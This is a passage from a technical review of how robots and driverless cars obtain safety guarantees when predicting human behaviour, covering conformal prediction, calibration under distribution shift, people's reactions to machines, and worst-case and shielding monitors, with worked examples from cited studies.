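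Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learn a limit on a driver's acceleration that depends on the positions and speeds of both cars. A search tool looks for accelerations that make the controlled car fail. The method then draws a boundary that includes every recorded acceleration and excludes as many of the harmful ones as possible. The two steps repeat until the tool finds no failures. In a lane change, the tool at first found failures in which the other driver sped up and blocked the controlled car. After four rounds it found no failures, and the researchers call the controller verified. When they removed the controller's collision-avoidance rule, the tool found a crash.

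This limit comes with a statistical guarantee. If the boundary uses ten features and is fitted to 10,000 independent moments of driving, we can be 95% confident that a new moment has at most about a 0.2% chance of falling outside it. That is much stronger than a limit that a quarter of pairs exceed, but it applies only to single moments. Over an encounter of 100 moments, the chance of leaving the boundary at least once could be as high as 19%. The guarantee also assumes that the moments are independent, and moments from the same drive are not, which was also the problem with the recorded commuters in the previous section.

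Where there are no recordings, the boundary depends largely on what would harm the car. If a sudden acceleration is missing from the data and causes a crash, the method tries to exclude it, and the car passes the next round more easily. Chen and colleagues limit how often such exclusions are wrong on average, but the errors may come at the moments that lead to a crash.

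## Can measured prediction errors stand in for a correct human model?

The methods described so far need a limit on the human model's error, which is hard to obtain. Conformal prediction takes a predictor of any quality, measures its errors on recorded cases, and uses them to draw a region around each new prediction. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines these regions with a planner that keeps a vehicle out of them. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is badly wrong, but only if the next person resembles the recorded ones in a precise sense.

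### From recorded errors to a safe plan

In split conformal prediction, the common version, the engineer trains the predictor on one part of the recordings and measures its errors on the rest, called the calibration set. For each pedestrian in the calibration set, the engineer computes a score, such as the distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions one second later.

Suppose there are N = 99 calibration pedestrians and the allowed chance of a miss, δ, is 5%. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

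⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is the 95th. That distance, C, becomes the radius of a disc around the predicted position of every new pedestrian.

The proof assumes that the new pedestrian is like the other 99, so her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking and is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. The formula has a "+ 1" because her score takes a place too. With only 20 recordings, a radius that covers 19 of them (95%) would cover a new pedestrian with probability 19/21, or 90.5%, so the formula uses the 20th score instead.

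If there are too few recordings, the rank is larger than N and the disc has to be infinite. A finite disc with a 5% chance of a miss requires at least 19 recordings, and one with a one-in-a-million chance requires at least 999,999.

A plan covers many time steps, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed chance of a miss among them. If 5% is allowed over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration recordings, the radius for each step is the fifth-largest error at that step. The chance of a miss anywhere in the plan is then at most 5%.

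The planner then adds the radius C to its safety distance. If the car must stay half a metre from a pedestrian, it keeps at least 0.5 + C metres from her predicted position. As long as the prediction is off by no more than C, the true distance is at least half a metre. This holds for every plan that respects the margin, so searching many plans doesn't make the certificate too optimistic, unlike with the fitted models earlier. The theorem assumes that the planner always finds a plan that respects the margin, and that the car's driving does not change how people move.

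The researchers tested the method on simulated pedestrians. In one set of scenes, the pedestrians stayed inside their regions at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 scenes (99.6%), well above the guaranteed 95%. Dividing the allowance is cautious because a prediction that is wrong at one step is often wrong at the next, and the sum counts both misses.

In a second test, a car crossed a busy intersection in the simulator CARLA and broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs. This supports the theorem less than it seems to. Each run had 60 steps, but the researchers divided the 5% among 30 steps, which supports a limit of only 10%. They also used the smallest radius found for each prediction distance and let the planner breach the margin when it had no other plan.

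### The predictor can be wrong

The counting argument doesn't require an accurate predictor. A predictor that lacks features or assumes the wrong motives still gets valid regions, because its mistakes show up in the calibration scores. However, a bad predictor makes the regions larger and the car more cautious.

Other methods have to rely on the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty. *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bethge, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2023) fits separate models for drivers who turn left, turn right or go straight at an intersection, each giving a predicted path and a confidence interval around it. Its safety theorem assumes that the driver stays within that interval with the stated probability, which a misspecified model does not ensure. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) builds a predictor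 of body movement that also estimates its own uncertainty, and adds a conformal step because such estimates can be wrong when the model is misspecified.

A valid prediction region can still leave out the dangerous behaviour. Suppose 4% of pedestrians step into the road, but the predictor always predicts that they will stand still. The 95% region is a point at the kerb, which meets its target by covering the 96% who stay put but misses everyone who steps out. The region reaches the road only if the engineer sets the target above 96%. For an action taken by one person in 10,000, the target must be above 99.99%, which requires at least 10,000 recordings.

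The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. A pedestrian outside a bar is not exchangeable with pedestrians recorded outside an office. A moment from a stranger's walk is also not exchangeable with 100,000 moments recorded from the same 100 commuters, because the commuters' moments resemble one another more than they resemble the stranger's.

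*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by treating a whole sequence of movement as one case. The moments within a sequence can then depend on each other in any way, but the sequences must still be exchangeable. On Human3.6M, a standard set of recordings of people doing everyday things such as walking and eating, its regions contained the whole movement 90.3% of the time, against a target of 90%. The regions were calibrated and tested on the same person, so the result does not show how well they would fit someone else.

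### An average over people and over calibration sets

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% coverage is an average over everyone the car might meet. If one pedestrian in ten is distracted, a region could contain every attentive pedestrian and only half of the distracted ones, and still have 95% coverage. More recordings would not change this, as with the confidence intervals for the average pedestrian.

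The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The engineer records only one, and it may contain unusually predictable people. With 99 recordings, there is about a 9% chance that the true coverage is below 92%, and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage should use the 98th score instead of the 95th.

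There is little evidence on how coverage varies between kinds of people, but Wei and colleagues report how it varies between activities. Coverage ranged from 88.6% to 91.6% across 15 activities in Human3.6M. They seem to have calibrated each activity separately, because the regions for sitting down were more than twice as large as those for eating, and the method gives every case in one calibration a region of the same size. A single region size for all activities would probably have covered sitting down less often than eating.

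Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference. Their predictor measures how unfamiliar each case is compared with its training data, and its error on the most unfamiliar tenth was 1.79 times the average. A fixed-size region would miss these cases more often than the rest.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, so that the guarantee holds within each one. Hossain and colleagues describe a version that groups cases by how unfamiliar they are. As with separate models, the machine must be able to identify each case's group, and each group needs its own recordings. A target of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 recordings per group.

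For safety, predictions matter most when a person is about to be hit. Wei and colleagues also used CHICO, a set of recordings of factory workers beside a robot arm that includes 226 collisions. They measured coverage only on sequences without a collision, where it averaged 89.9%. They then tested a collision warning on two workers. With the point prediction alone, the warning caught 47% of the dangerous cases. Adding the regions raised this to 68% but lowered the share of correct warnings from 82% to 65%. The warning required at least a fifth of a wrist's region to overlap the danger zone, so a missed case does not always mean that the worker left the region. Still, even with regions that had close to 90% coverage in ordinary work, the warning missed about a third of the dangerous cases.

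### Rebuilding a bound for a robot arm

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) aimed for a much lower failure rate in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Their system uses cameras to locate 13 of a worker's joints. It predicts each joint's position at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds from two seconds of past movement, and draws a sphere around each predicted position. The score is the prediction error divided by the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty, so the spheres grow when that estimate is higher. Each sphere has a target coverage of 99.99%.

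A safety program called SARA shield then checks the arm's next movement. It allows the movement only if the arm could stop completely without entering any space the worker might occupy by then.

A dangerous failure is a contact during a movement that the program had approved. This can happen only if at least one joint was outside its sphere, so the rate of dangerous failures per hour is at most the product of three factors.

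| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks per hour | 900,000 | One check every 4 milliseconds |
| Chance that a prediction fails | At most 1.3 × 10⁻² | 434 failures in recordings of one person |
| Chance of a contact, given a failed prediction | At most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ simulated placements |
| Dangerous failures per hour | At most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Product of the three |

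The bound corresponds to about one dangerous failure in 120 years of continuous operation. The second and third factors are upper limits that allow for chance in the test data. Thumm and colleagues report the result with 99.999% confidence.

A prediction has 130 spheres and fails if any of them misses, so it can fail much more often than a single sphere. The first two factors alone allow 11,700 failed predictions an hour, so nearly all of the safety comes from the third factor, which reflects how rarely the simulated worker was in the wrong place when a prediction failed. By the same formula, a fifth contact would have raised the bound to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, above the target limit of 10⁻⁶.

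Calibration was still essential. Spheres based on the predictor's own uncertainty and the assumption that its errors were normally distributed missed 0.68% of joint positions instead of the intended 0.01%. The simulation then had 24,722 contacts, and the bound rose to 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, about 17,000 times higher. Another version, with one calibrated threshold covering all 130 positions at once, had no contacts and lowered the bound to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the typical region was 4.6 times larger, so the arm would have to stop more often.

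The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ depends on several conditions, the most important probably being the choice of people. The calibration data were half of one person's recordings, and the test data came from one other person. The spheres missed the second person's joints 1.6 times in 10,000, against a target of 1 in 10,000. The 99.999% confidence accounts for the limited amount of her movement that was recorded, but not for differences between her and the next worker, which nobody can estimate from a single test subject.

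The researchers ran the 2.65 × 10¹¹ trials by replaying each of the 434 failed predictions about 600 million times, with the person at random positions and angles within 10 metres of the arm and the arm at a random point in a pick-and-place routine. No worker was near the robot in any of them. The trials give a precise estimate of how often these failures would lead to a contact. But if the recordings don't include a movement, such as a sudden lunge towards a falling part, replaying them in more positions cannot add it.

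The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone who works beside the arm all day might spend much longer in its path. If ten times the exposure led to ten times as many contacts, the same formula would give a bound of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

Thumm and colleagues also removed every test movement in which a body part exceeded 2.0 metres per second, the maximum speed assumed in the relevant industrial standard. Fast movements are probably among the hardest to predict, so the test may have left out some of the worst failures. The system also assumes exactly one person is present.

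A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs was meant to catch cases that the calibration did not cover. It removed only 2 of the original 436 failures, so almost all of the failures happened on inputs that it did not flag as unfamiliar.

The researchers call the result "necessary but not sufficient" for their target safety level. Certification also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and their system has no backup if its single processing chain fails.

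### Where coverage fell short

A conformal guarantee applies to the quantity that the engineer calibrated, which may not be the one that determines safety. Thumm and colleagues cite a method by Ma and colleagues that predicts body movement in a latent space, a compressed numerical code that a neural network learns. Ma and colleagues calibrated the prediction regions for this code, with a target coverage of 95%. That guarantee does not extend to body positions, which determine whether a robot hits someone. When Ma and colleagues checked the body positions, coverage was 79.3%, so the regions missed about four times as often as intended.

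*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* missed its target for a different reason. The method predicts a safety value for each possible robot action and requires that value to exceed zero by a margin. It limits the average amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin, rather than how often it does so. By a standard inequality, if the average excess is at most 0.01, the probability that the excess is larger than ε is at most 0.01/ε.

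For 99% confidence, the robot therefore needs an extra margin of ε = 1. The researchers set the average to 0.01 and aimed for 99%, but their published algorithm does not appear to add the extra margin. It also replaces the calibrated margin with a neural network's estimate, so the robot can be less cautious in easy situations. The theorem does not cover errors in that estimate, and the researchers blame those errors for the missed target.

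The method still helped. In a simulated crowd, the robot collided with someone in 3.0% of runs, compared with 38.8% for a controller that ignored uncertainty about people. But its rate of safety violations, most of which did not end in a collision, was 53.2%. In a simpler test, where one person walked towards the robot, the collision rate was 2% and the violation rate was 15%. The 99% target applies to each step of a tenth of a second, and a run in the simpler test had 80 steps, so these rates do not show how far the robot was from the target at each step.

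A fixed margin taken directly from the calibration reduced violations in the simpler test to 1%, but the robot reached its goal in only 14% of runs, compared with 78% with the adjustable margin.

### Moving to a different population

If the new population differs from the recorded one by no more than a known amount, the engineer can enlarge the regions to compensate. The simplest correction uses total variation distance, the same measure as in the Hε bound. If the distance between the old and new score distributions is at most r, coverage can fall by at most r. To keep 95% coverage with r = 0.03, the engineer calibrates for 98%.

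The correction stops working once r reaches the allowed chance of a miss. Suppose a car moves from a street where one pedestrian in ten is distracted to one where two in ten are. The distance between the two populations could be as large as 0.1, so the engineer would have to calibrate for 105% coverage to keep 95%, which is impossible. For a failure rate of one in a million, the distance would have to be less than one in a million.

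The value r measures a change in the prediction errors, not in the behaviour, so if people on the new street walk faster but the predictor is equally accurate, the regions need no correction.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible correction, which allows every error to grow by up to a fixed amount and a fixed share of cases to change in any way. If errors grow by up to 10 centimetres and 2% of people behave in a new way, the engineer calibrates for 97% instead of 95% and adds 10 centimetres to the radius. This correction suits a street where everybody is slightly less predictable, because total variation distance can be close to 1 even when every error grows by only a centimetre.

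Both corrections need a limit on the shift, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions, or calculate it from the error of a model that generates artificial calibration scores. Where no such recordings exist, they pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen. This again relies on an assumption about human behaviour, that people in the new conditions behave much like people in the nearest familiar ones.

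The main idea is to keep the shift small before correcting for it. The machine measures a feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces calibration scores for those conditions. The correction then only has to cover the difference between the generated scores and the real ones.

They tested this in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, using ten environments that differed in where the obstacles were heading. The generative model was trained on five of them. The coverage target was 90%. The original method of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated once in a fixed environment, often led to collisions when the vehicle followed a plan made at the start. Using generated scores without a correction also led to some safety violations. With the correction, coverage stayed at or above 90% in all ten environments, including the five not used for training,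 and the vehicle almost never broke its safety distance.

The shifts in this test were small and smooth, and the obstacles' average sideways speed alone was enough to tell the environments apart. Similarly, a camera may be able to measure traffic density, but it is less likely to detect that the people on a street have been drinking. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by people's reactions to the machine for future work.

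## What happens to the guarantee when people react to the machine?

Conformal prediction's guarantee requires new people to behave like the recorded ones, but the machine can change how people behave. Suppose an engineer records pedestrians at the kerb as a fast car passes without slowing, and 2% of them step out. The engineer then designs a car that slows early and fails to stop for one in 1,000 of the people who step out. Using the recorded 2%, the engineer computes a risk of one collision per 50,000 pedestrians. But people take the early slowing as a sign that they can cross, and 30% of them step out. The real risk is about one in 3,300, fifteen times the computed risk.

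The engineer can find the correct figure of 30% by recording again around the polite car. But if the planner then uses this figure to choose a third way of driving, people may change their behaviour again, because they react to how the car drives. A change in behaviour caused by the machine's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) is called an interaction-induced shift. More recordings under the old policy do not help, because they only measure the old behaviour more precisely.

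### Walkers crossing a robot's path

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016), Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues asked seven people to walk across a gymnasium while a robot drove across their path in a straight line at constant speed. The walker would have passed first in 174 of the 243 trials if neither had changed course, but gave way in 70 of those (40%). No walker who was due to pass second went first. When two people cross paths, they usually pass in the order their initial courses predict.

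The team then programmed the same type of robot to move aside as a person would. In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (2018), ten people were due to pass first in 166 of 279 trials and gave way in 22 of those (13%). A human model fitted to people's behavior around the first robot would have predicted that people give way three times as often as they did around the second.

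The comparison is imperfect because the walkers were different people, and the researchers told the second group that the robot could adapt its path but told the first only that an obstacle would be moving. Some of the change may come from what people expected rather than how the robot moved. A new policy on a real street could change both people's expectations and the robot's movement.

### Drivers and pedestrians around driverless cars

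*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 people who drove through a virtual intersection with yield signs, where they met three types of driverless car. The human driver went first in 76% of trials with a car that always yielded, 5% with a car that never yielded, and 58% with a car trained to imitate human drivers. Part of this difference is automatic, since a car that waits lets the human go first.

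The researchers also fitted a separate model of the human driver for each type of car. Each model predicts the driver's acceleration from both vehicles' positions over three seconds, with a reaction delay of half a second. In one layout where the driverless car crossed first, the model for the yielding car predicts that people brake when the car is close, while the model for the car that never yields predicts that they accelerate because the car will soon be out of the way. Each model is a linear fit to the situations its own car produced, so some of the difference may come from those situations rather than from a change in how people respond. Either way, an engineer who used one model to verify the other car could get the direction of the driver's response wrong.

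In recordings from real roads, drivers also cut in differently ahead of autonomous cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the others, and a difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. But gaps below 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), so a model that shortened every gap by 2 metres would be wrong about the closest cut-ins.

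The shorter gaps may not be more dangerous. The cars cutting in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was usually growing. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked the same data set against independent recordings and advised caution in using it to model behaviour.

It is unclear whether pedestrians become bolder or more timid around automated cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated longer before crossing in front of automated cars, but accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far lane. In an Australian survey, 493 people reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. An engineer therefore cannot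 correct a model of ordinary traffic by making every pedestrian in it slightly bolder or more timid.

Even changing a driverless car's signals can affect whether people cross. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the share of people who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.50% when the car had an external display. These were stated choices, and the percentages are consistent with an increase from 1 to 13 people out of 153, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* found that the speed of a light animation on the car affected whether people crossed.

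### Allowing for the reaction before it happens

One response is to recalibrate after every policy change, but the new policy then runs without a valid guarantee until the new data arrive. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead adds an allowance in advance for people's reaction to the new policy. Lindemann, who developed the earlier conformal planner, co-wrote the paper.

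The method works in episodes. The car starts with a prediction radius so large that its first policy is safe with the required probability. The engineer runs that policy many times and finds the radius q that would have been enough. The next policy π′ will change how people move, so its radius r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + β‖π′ − π‖.

Here ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest change in the car's controls at any time step, and β limits how strongly people react. The limit comes from the sensitivity inequality

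max over t of ‖y_t(π′) − y_t(π)‖ ≤ β‖π′ − π‖,

where y_t(π) is the person's position at time t under policy π. If no one's path moves by more than this amount, no prediction error can grow by more than this amount either, so the enlarged radius still covers enough people.

The new policy depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on the policy. The researchers solve this either by searching for a radius that satisfies the condition or by assuming that the controls change by at most L for each metre of radius. With κ = βL, the condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. When q is below the old radius r, the smallest solution is

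r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose people dodge more when a car passes closer, so that a car keeping a margin of r metres actually needs a margin of 1.5 − r/2 metres. The table compares plain recalibration with the method at κ = 0.6, ignoring sampling error.

| Episode | Plain: used | Plain: needed | With allowance: used | With allowance: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
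| 1 | 0.50 m | 1.25 m | 1.06 m | 0.97 m |
| 2 | 1.25 m | 0.88 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 3 | 0.88 m | 1.06 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

Plain recalibration gives too small a margin in every second episode, while the method with the allowance always has enough.

The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided the planner can find a plan with the enlarged radius. This holds in each episode, whether or not the radius settles. But the confidence applies to each episode separately. With δ at 5%, as in the experiments, the allowed chances that a guarantee fails add up to 100% over 20 episodes, so the theorem does not ensure that all 20 guarantees hold together.

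Higher safety levels also require far more data. For 90% safety with 1,000 runs, the method calibrates at about 93.9% to allow for an unlucky sample. For 99.99% safety, the same correction would require about 150 million runs of each policy. A correction designed for rare events would need about 30,000 runs, which is still a lot to repeat after every software update.

The published proof requires κ below 1/3 for the radius to settle, because it bounds the error's growth in each episode by a factor of 2κ/(1 − κ). When sampling error is negligible, this condition is stricter than necessary, because a radius that starts above its final value only shrinks towards it. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1.

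That explains why the radius still fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in a test with simulated drones, even though the researchers set κ to 0.6. The drones had learned to fly together and avoid one another, which kept the shift small. The test does not show that the allowance prevented any collisions, because all the methods compared avoided every collision.

In the other, more informative test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor assumed that she would ignore it. With the allowance, the regions met their 90% target and the radius settled near 0.78 metres. With plain recalibration, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes before recovering. Coverage was also near zero with a radius of about 0.54 metres, which had been calibrated with a pedestrian who did not react to the car.

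### When the other guarantees begin

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternate between recording behaviour and updating the margins, but they add no allowance for the next reaction. They look for a fixed point, where the margins produce behaviour that leads to the same margins. One constant limits how much behaviour changes when the margins change, and another limits how much the calibrated margins change when behaviour changes. If the product of the two is below 1, each round brings the system closer to the fixed point. The safety guarantee applies only to the policy at that point, not to the policies deployed before reaching it.

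*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids deploying the intermediate policies by simulating the crowd's reaction to each proposed plan. The robot calibrates its margins on the simulated people, makes a new plan and repeats until the plan and margins settle or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If it stops at the limit, its margins are based on simulated reactions to the previous plan. Even if the plan and margins settle, the guarantee applies to a real crowd only if the errors in predicting real people resemble those in predicting the simulated ones.

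*Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the planned controls to the predictor as an input. It divides the possible situations into small regions and calibrates each separately. Within a region, it assumes a limit on how fast the distribution of prediction errors can change from one situation to another, and raises the calibration target accordingly.

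| Method | When the guarantee begins | What it assumes about reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | First policy, then every update | A limit on how far each person's path can move |
| Binny and Dixit | At the fixed point | A limit on how much overall behaviour can change |
| Huang and colleagues | When plan and margins settle | Simulated people react like real ones |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | First plan | A limit on how fast prediction errors change between similar situations |

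All four teams tested their methods in simulation, without real people reacting to the machine. Prashar's earlier thesis, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (2024), also used a simulator. Its method uses a limit on the difference between the old and new distributions to enlarge the regions when another vehicle behaves unusually.

### People who respond in jumps

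The constant β is a claim about people, and the published formula for it grows quickly with time. It has the form

β = c(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)),

where c limits how much the car's changed motion can shift the person in one step, and L limits how much one step can magnify an existing shift. For the simulated pedestrian, as long as she stays at least 0.8 metres from the car, L is about 1.076. Over the test's 50 steps, β comes to about 190. Changing the car's speed by 0.1 metres per second would then add 19 metres to the radius. Yet the pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 metre per second, so over those five seconds her path could shift by at most 10 metres.

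Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too cautious and suggest estimating β from data. The engineer would try a range of policies and take the steepest change found between any two. A simulator can replay the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, against each policy, but on a real street nobody can observe how the same encounter would have gone if the car had followed a different policy.

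More seriously, some reactions have no finite β. Suppose a pedestrian keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second if the car is at least three seconds away, and otherwise steps back at 1 metre per second. When the car is 30 metres away, she walks on if its speed is 10 metres per second and steps back if it is 10.1. After two seconds, her positions in the two cases are 4.8 metres apart, so β must be at least 48. If the higher speed is 10.01 metres per second instead, β must be at least 480. The required β grows without bound as the higher speed approaches 10 metres per second.

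Such switches are ordinary behaviour, like the running and turning back that Wang and colleagues included in their pedestrian model. In Vassallo's first experiment, walkers who were narrowly ahead and kept their lead typically passed 0.94 metres in front of the robot, while those who gave way passed 0.58 metres behind it. The researchers estimated that the switch came at a predicted gap of about 0.8 metres, although the two groups overlapped. With the robot that moved aside, the switch came at about 0.39 metres, so changing the robot's policy can also move the threshold.

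A physical limit on speed still holds when people change their path in response to the machine. If nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, then two seconds later a person can be at most 12 metres from where they would otherwise have been. But an engineer who relies on that limit is using a worst-case model again, which makes the machine excessively cautious.

Differences between people can help. If people turn back at different car speeds, the share who turn back may grow gradually as the car speeds up, even though each person's choice is abrupt. But the radius can still jump. Suppose 4% of people turn back and end up 2 metres from their predicted positions, while the rest stay within half a metre. A radius of half a metre is then enough for a 95% region. If a small change in the car's driving raises that share to 6%, the radius must be 2 metres.

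The method of Wang, Feng and colleagues can handle this case because it limits the change in the whole error distribution, not in each person's path. They acknowledge that the change can be sharp where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing, and suggest using a separate limit for each region. The number of regions and recordings needed depends on the safety target. Suppose the share of pedestrians who cross rises steadily from 10% to 90% as the car's arrival time goes from two seconds to four, and the engineer reserves half the allowed failures for the change in the error distribution. A 95% guarantee then needs 32 regions and about 1,250 recordings. A 99.99% guarantee needs 16,000 regions and about 320 million recordings, even if arrival time is the only factor.

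### People who learn what to expect

Wang, Feng and colleagues also assume that people respond the same way to the same situation and the same planned movement, whatever policy produced them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the current policy determines how people behave. Both assumptions leave out what people have learned from earlier encounters. A pedestrian who has seen a company's cars yield a hundred times may step out where a newcomer would wait, even when the positions and speeds are identical.

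Some evidence suggests that people's expectations of a machine affect how they react to it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a study in which drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could recognise them. If the drivers had been reacting only to how the cars moved, the cars' appearance should have made no difference.

A calibration can also go out of date because people keep learning, even if the car doesn't change again. If people take three months to get used to a policy, a radius calibrated in its first week describes only their early reactions. Companies also change how their cars drive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo cars would now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. An oncoming driver who had learned to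 expect the cars to wait might leave them too little room.

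## What can a machine do when its human model stops fitting?

A human model can stop fitting in the middle of an encounter, when there is no time to record new data. Designers can prepare by assuming so little about people that the model rarely fails. They can also have the machine measure how well the model fits the person it is interacting with, and act more cautiously as the fit gets worse. Many systems do both, with the weak assumptions as a fallback.

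### Assuming only limits

The weakest useful human model assumes only a maximum speed at which people can move. ISO 13855, an international standard for placing light curtains and similar safeguards around machines, assumes that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their hands at up to 2 metres per second. If a machine takes half a second to stop, its light curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor reacts.

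Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, applies the same idea to driving. Its rule for following another car assumes a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. In a simplified form, the gap must be at least

vρ + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

where v is the following car's speed, ρ its reaction time and b its braking rate, w is the speed of the car ahead, and B is the hardest that car can brake. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and b and B are both 7 metres per second squared, the gap must be 10 metres. IEEE 2846, a later standard, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model for automated driving should make about other road users, but leaves the numbers to the designer.

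Such limits are also assumptions about people, and a single observation can contradict them. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres while the machine in the first example stops. If the car ahead brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead of 7, the safe gap is 16.3 metres, and a follower 10 metres behind will hit it. Thumm and colleagues had to remove movements faster than 2 metres per second from their test data, so the people they recorded sometimes exceeded the industrial limit.

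### The cost in caution

A worst-case monitor uses these limits to work out when the machine must take evasive action. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative in a collision. The worst-case safety value is

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over h of V(x′) },

where u is the machine's action, h is the person's action and x′ is the next state. If V(x) is at least zero, the machine can avoid a collision whatever the person does within the limits. The remaining states form the unsafe set. The monitor lets the ordinary planner drive until the car reaches the edge of this set, then takes over.

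Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, measured how often such a monitor intervenes. In simulated highway lane changes, the override rate was 28.3 when the other driver behaved as the planner predicted and 43.2 when she did so less reliably (apparently percentages of time steps). At a roundabout, the car abandoned its merge even though the other driver was making room.

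The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. They gave one monitor information it could not have on the road, namely the strongest steering, braking and acceleration the other driver would use over the next two seconds. Real drivers still entered states that this monitor classified as unsafe, because it assumed that the other driver would use those controls in the most dangerous way.

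### Assuming that people try to avoid a crash

A less cautious model assumes that people will at least try to protect themselves. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma et al., 2021), a person may do anything as long as she can still be sure of avoiding a crash by her own efforts. Once she can't, the model assumes she takes one of a set of backup actions, such as braking at or above some minimum rate while steering slightly. The robot also has a backup action, usually gentle braking in a straight line.

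Before each step, a program called a shield checks the action the robot's controller has chosen. It computes a region that contains every position the robot and the person could reach if the robot took that action and both then used their backup actions. If the robot and the person are certain to stop without touching, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the robot brakes. An allowed action therefore leaves the robot with a way to stop safely, provided the person also uses her backup action.

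The researchers paired the shield with a controller that ignored people and drove straight for its goal, and tested it on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left. In 100 simulated runs of each task, the shielded robot was always safe and only slightly slower than without the shield. But they had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible while remaining safe with those same simulated people.

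When 18 people steered the other car with a keyboard, the shielded robot was somewhat less safe than a slower, more cautious controller that had no safety proof. The shield's proof rules out collisions with anyone who meets its assumptions, so some users probably didn't brake as the proof assumed, although that assumption had looked reasonable before the test. The researchers had asked users to put safety first but try to beat the robot to the goal, and people may brake differently in a real car.

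A short delay in a person's reaction can be enough to break a safety guarantee. Suppose a robot car pulls out 30 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 10 metres per second, on the assumption that she will brake at 2 metres per second squared. She needs 25 metres to stop if she brakes immediately, but if she looks at her phone for one second first, she needs 35 metres, which is more than the gap.

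### Measuring how well the model fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let a robot keep its detailed human model but reduce its trust in that model when the person does something unexpected. They start from a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses action u in state x with probability

P(u | x, β) = exp(βQ(x,u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x,u′)),

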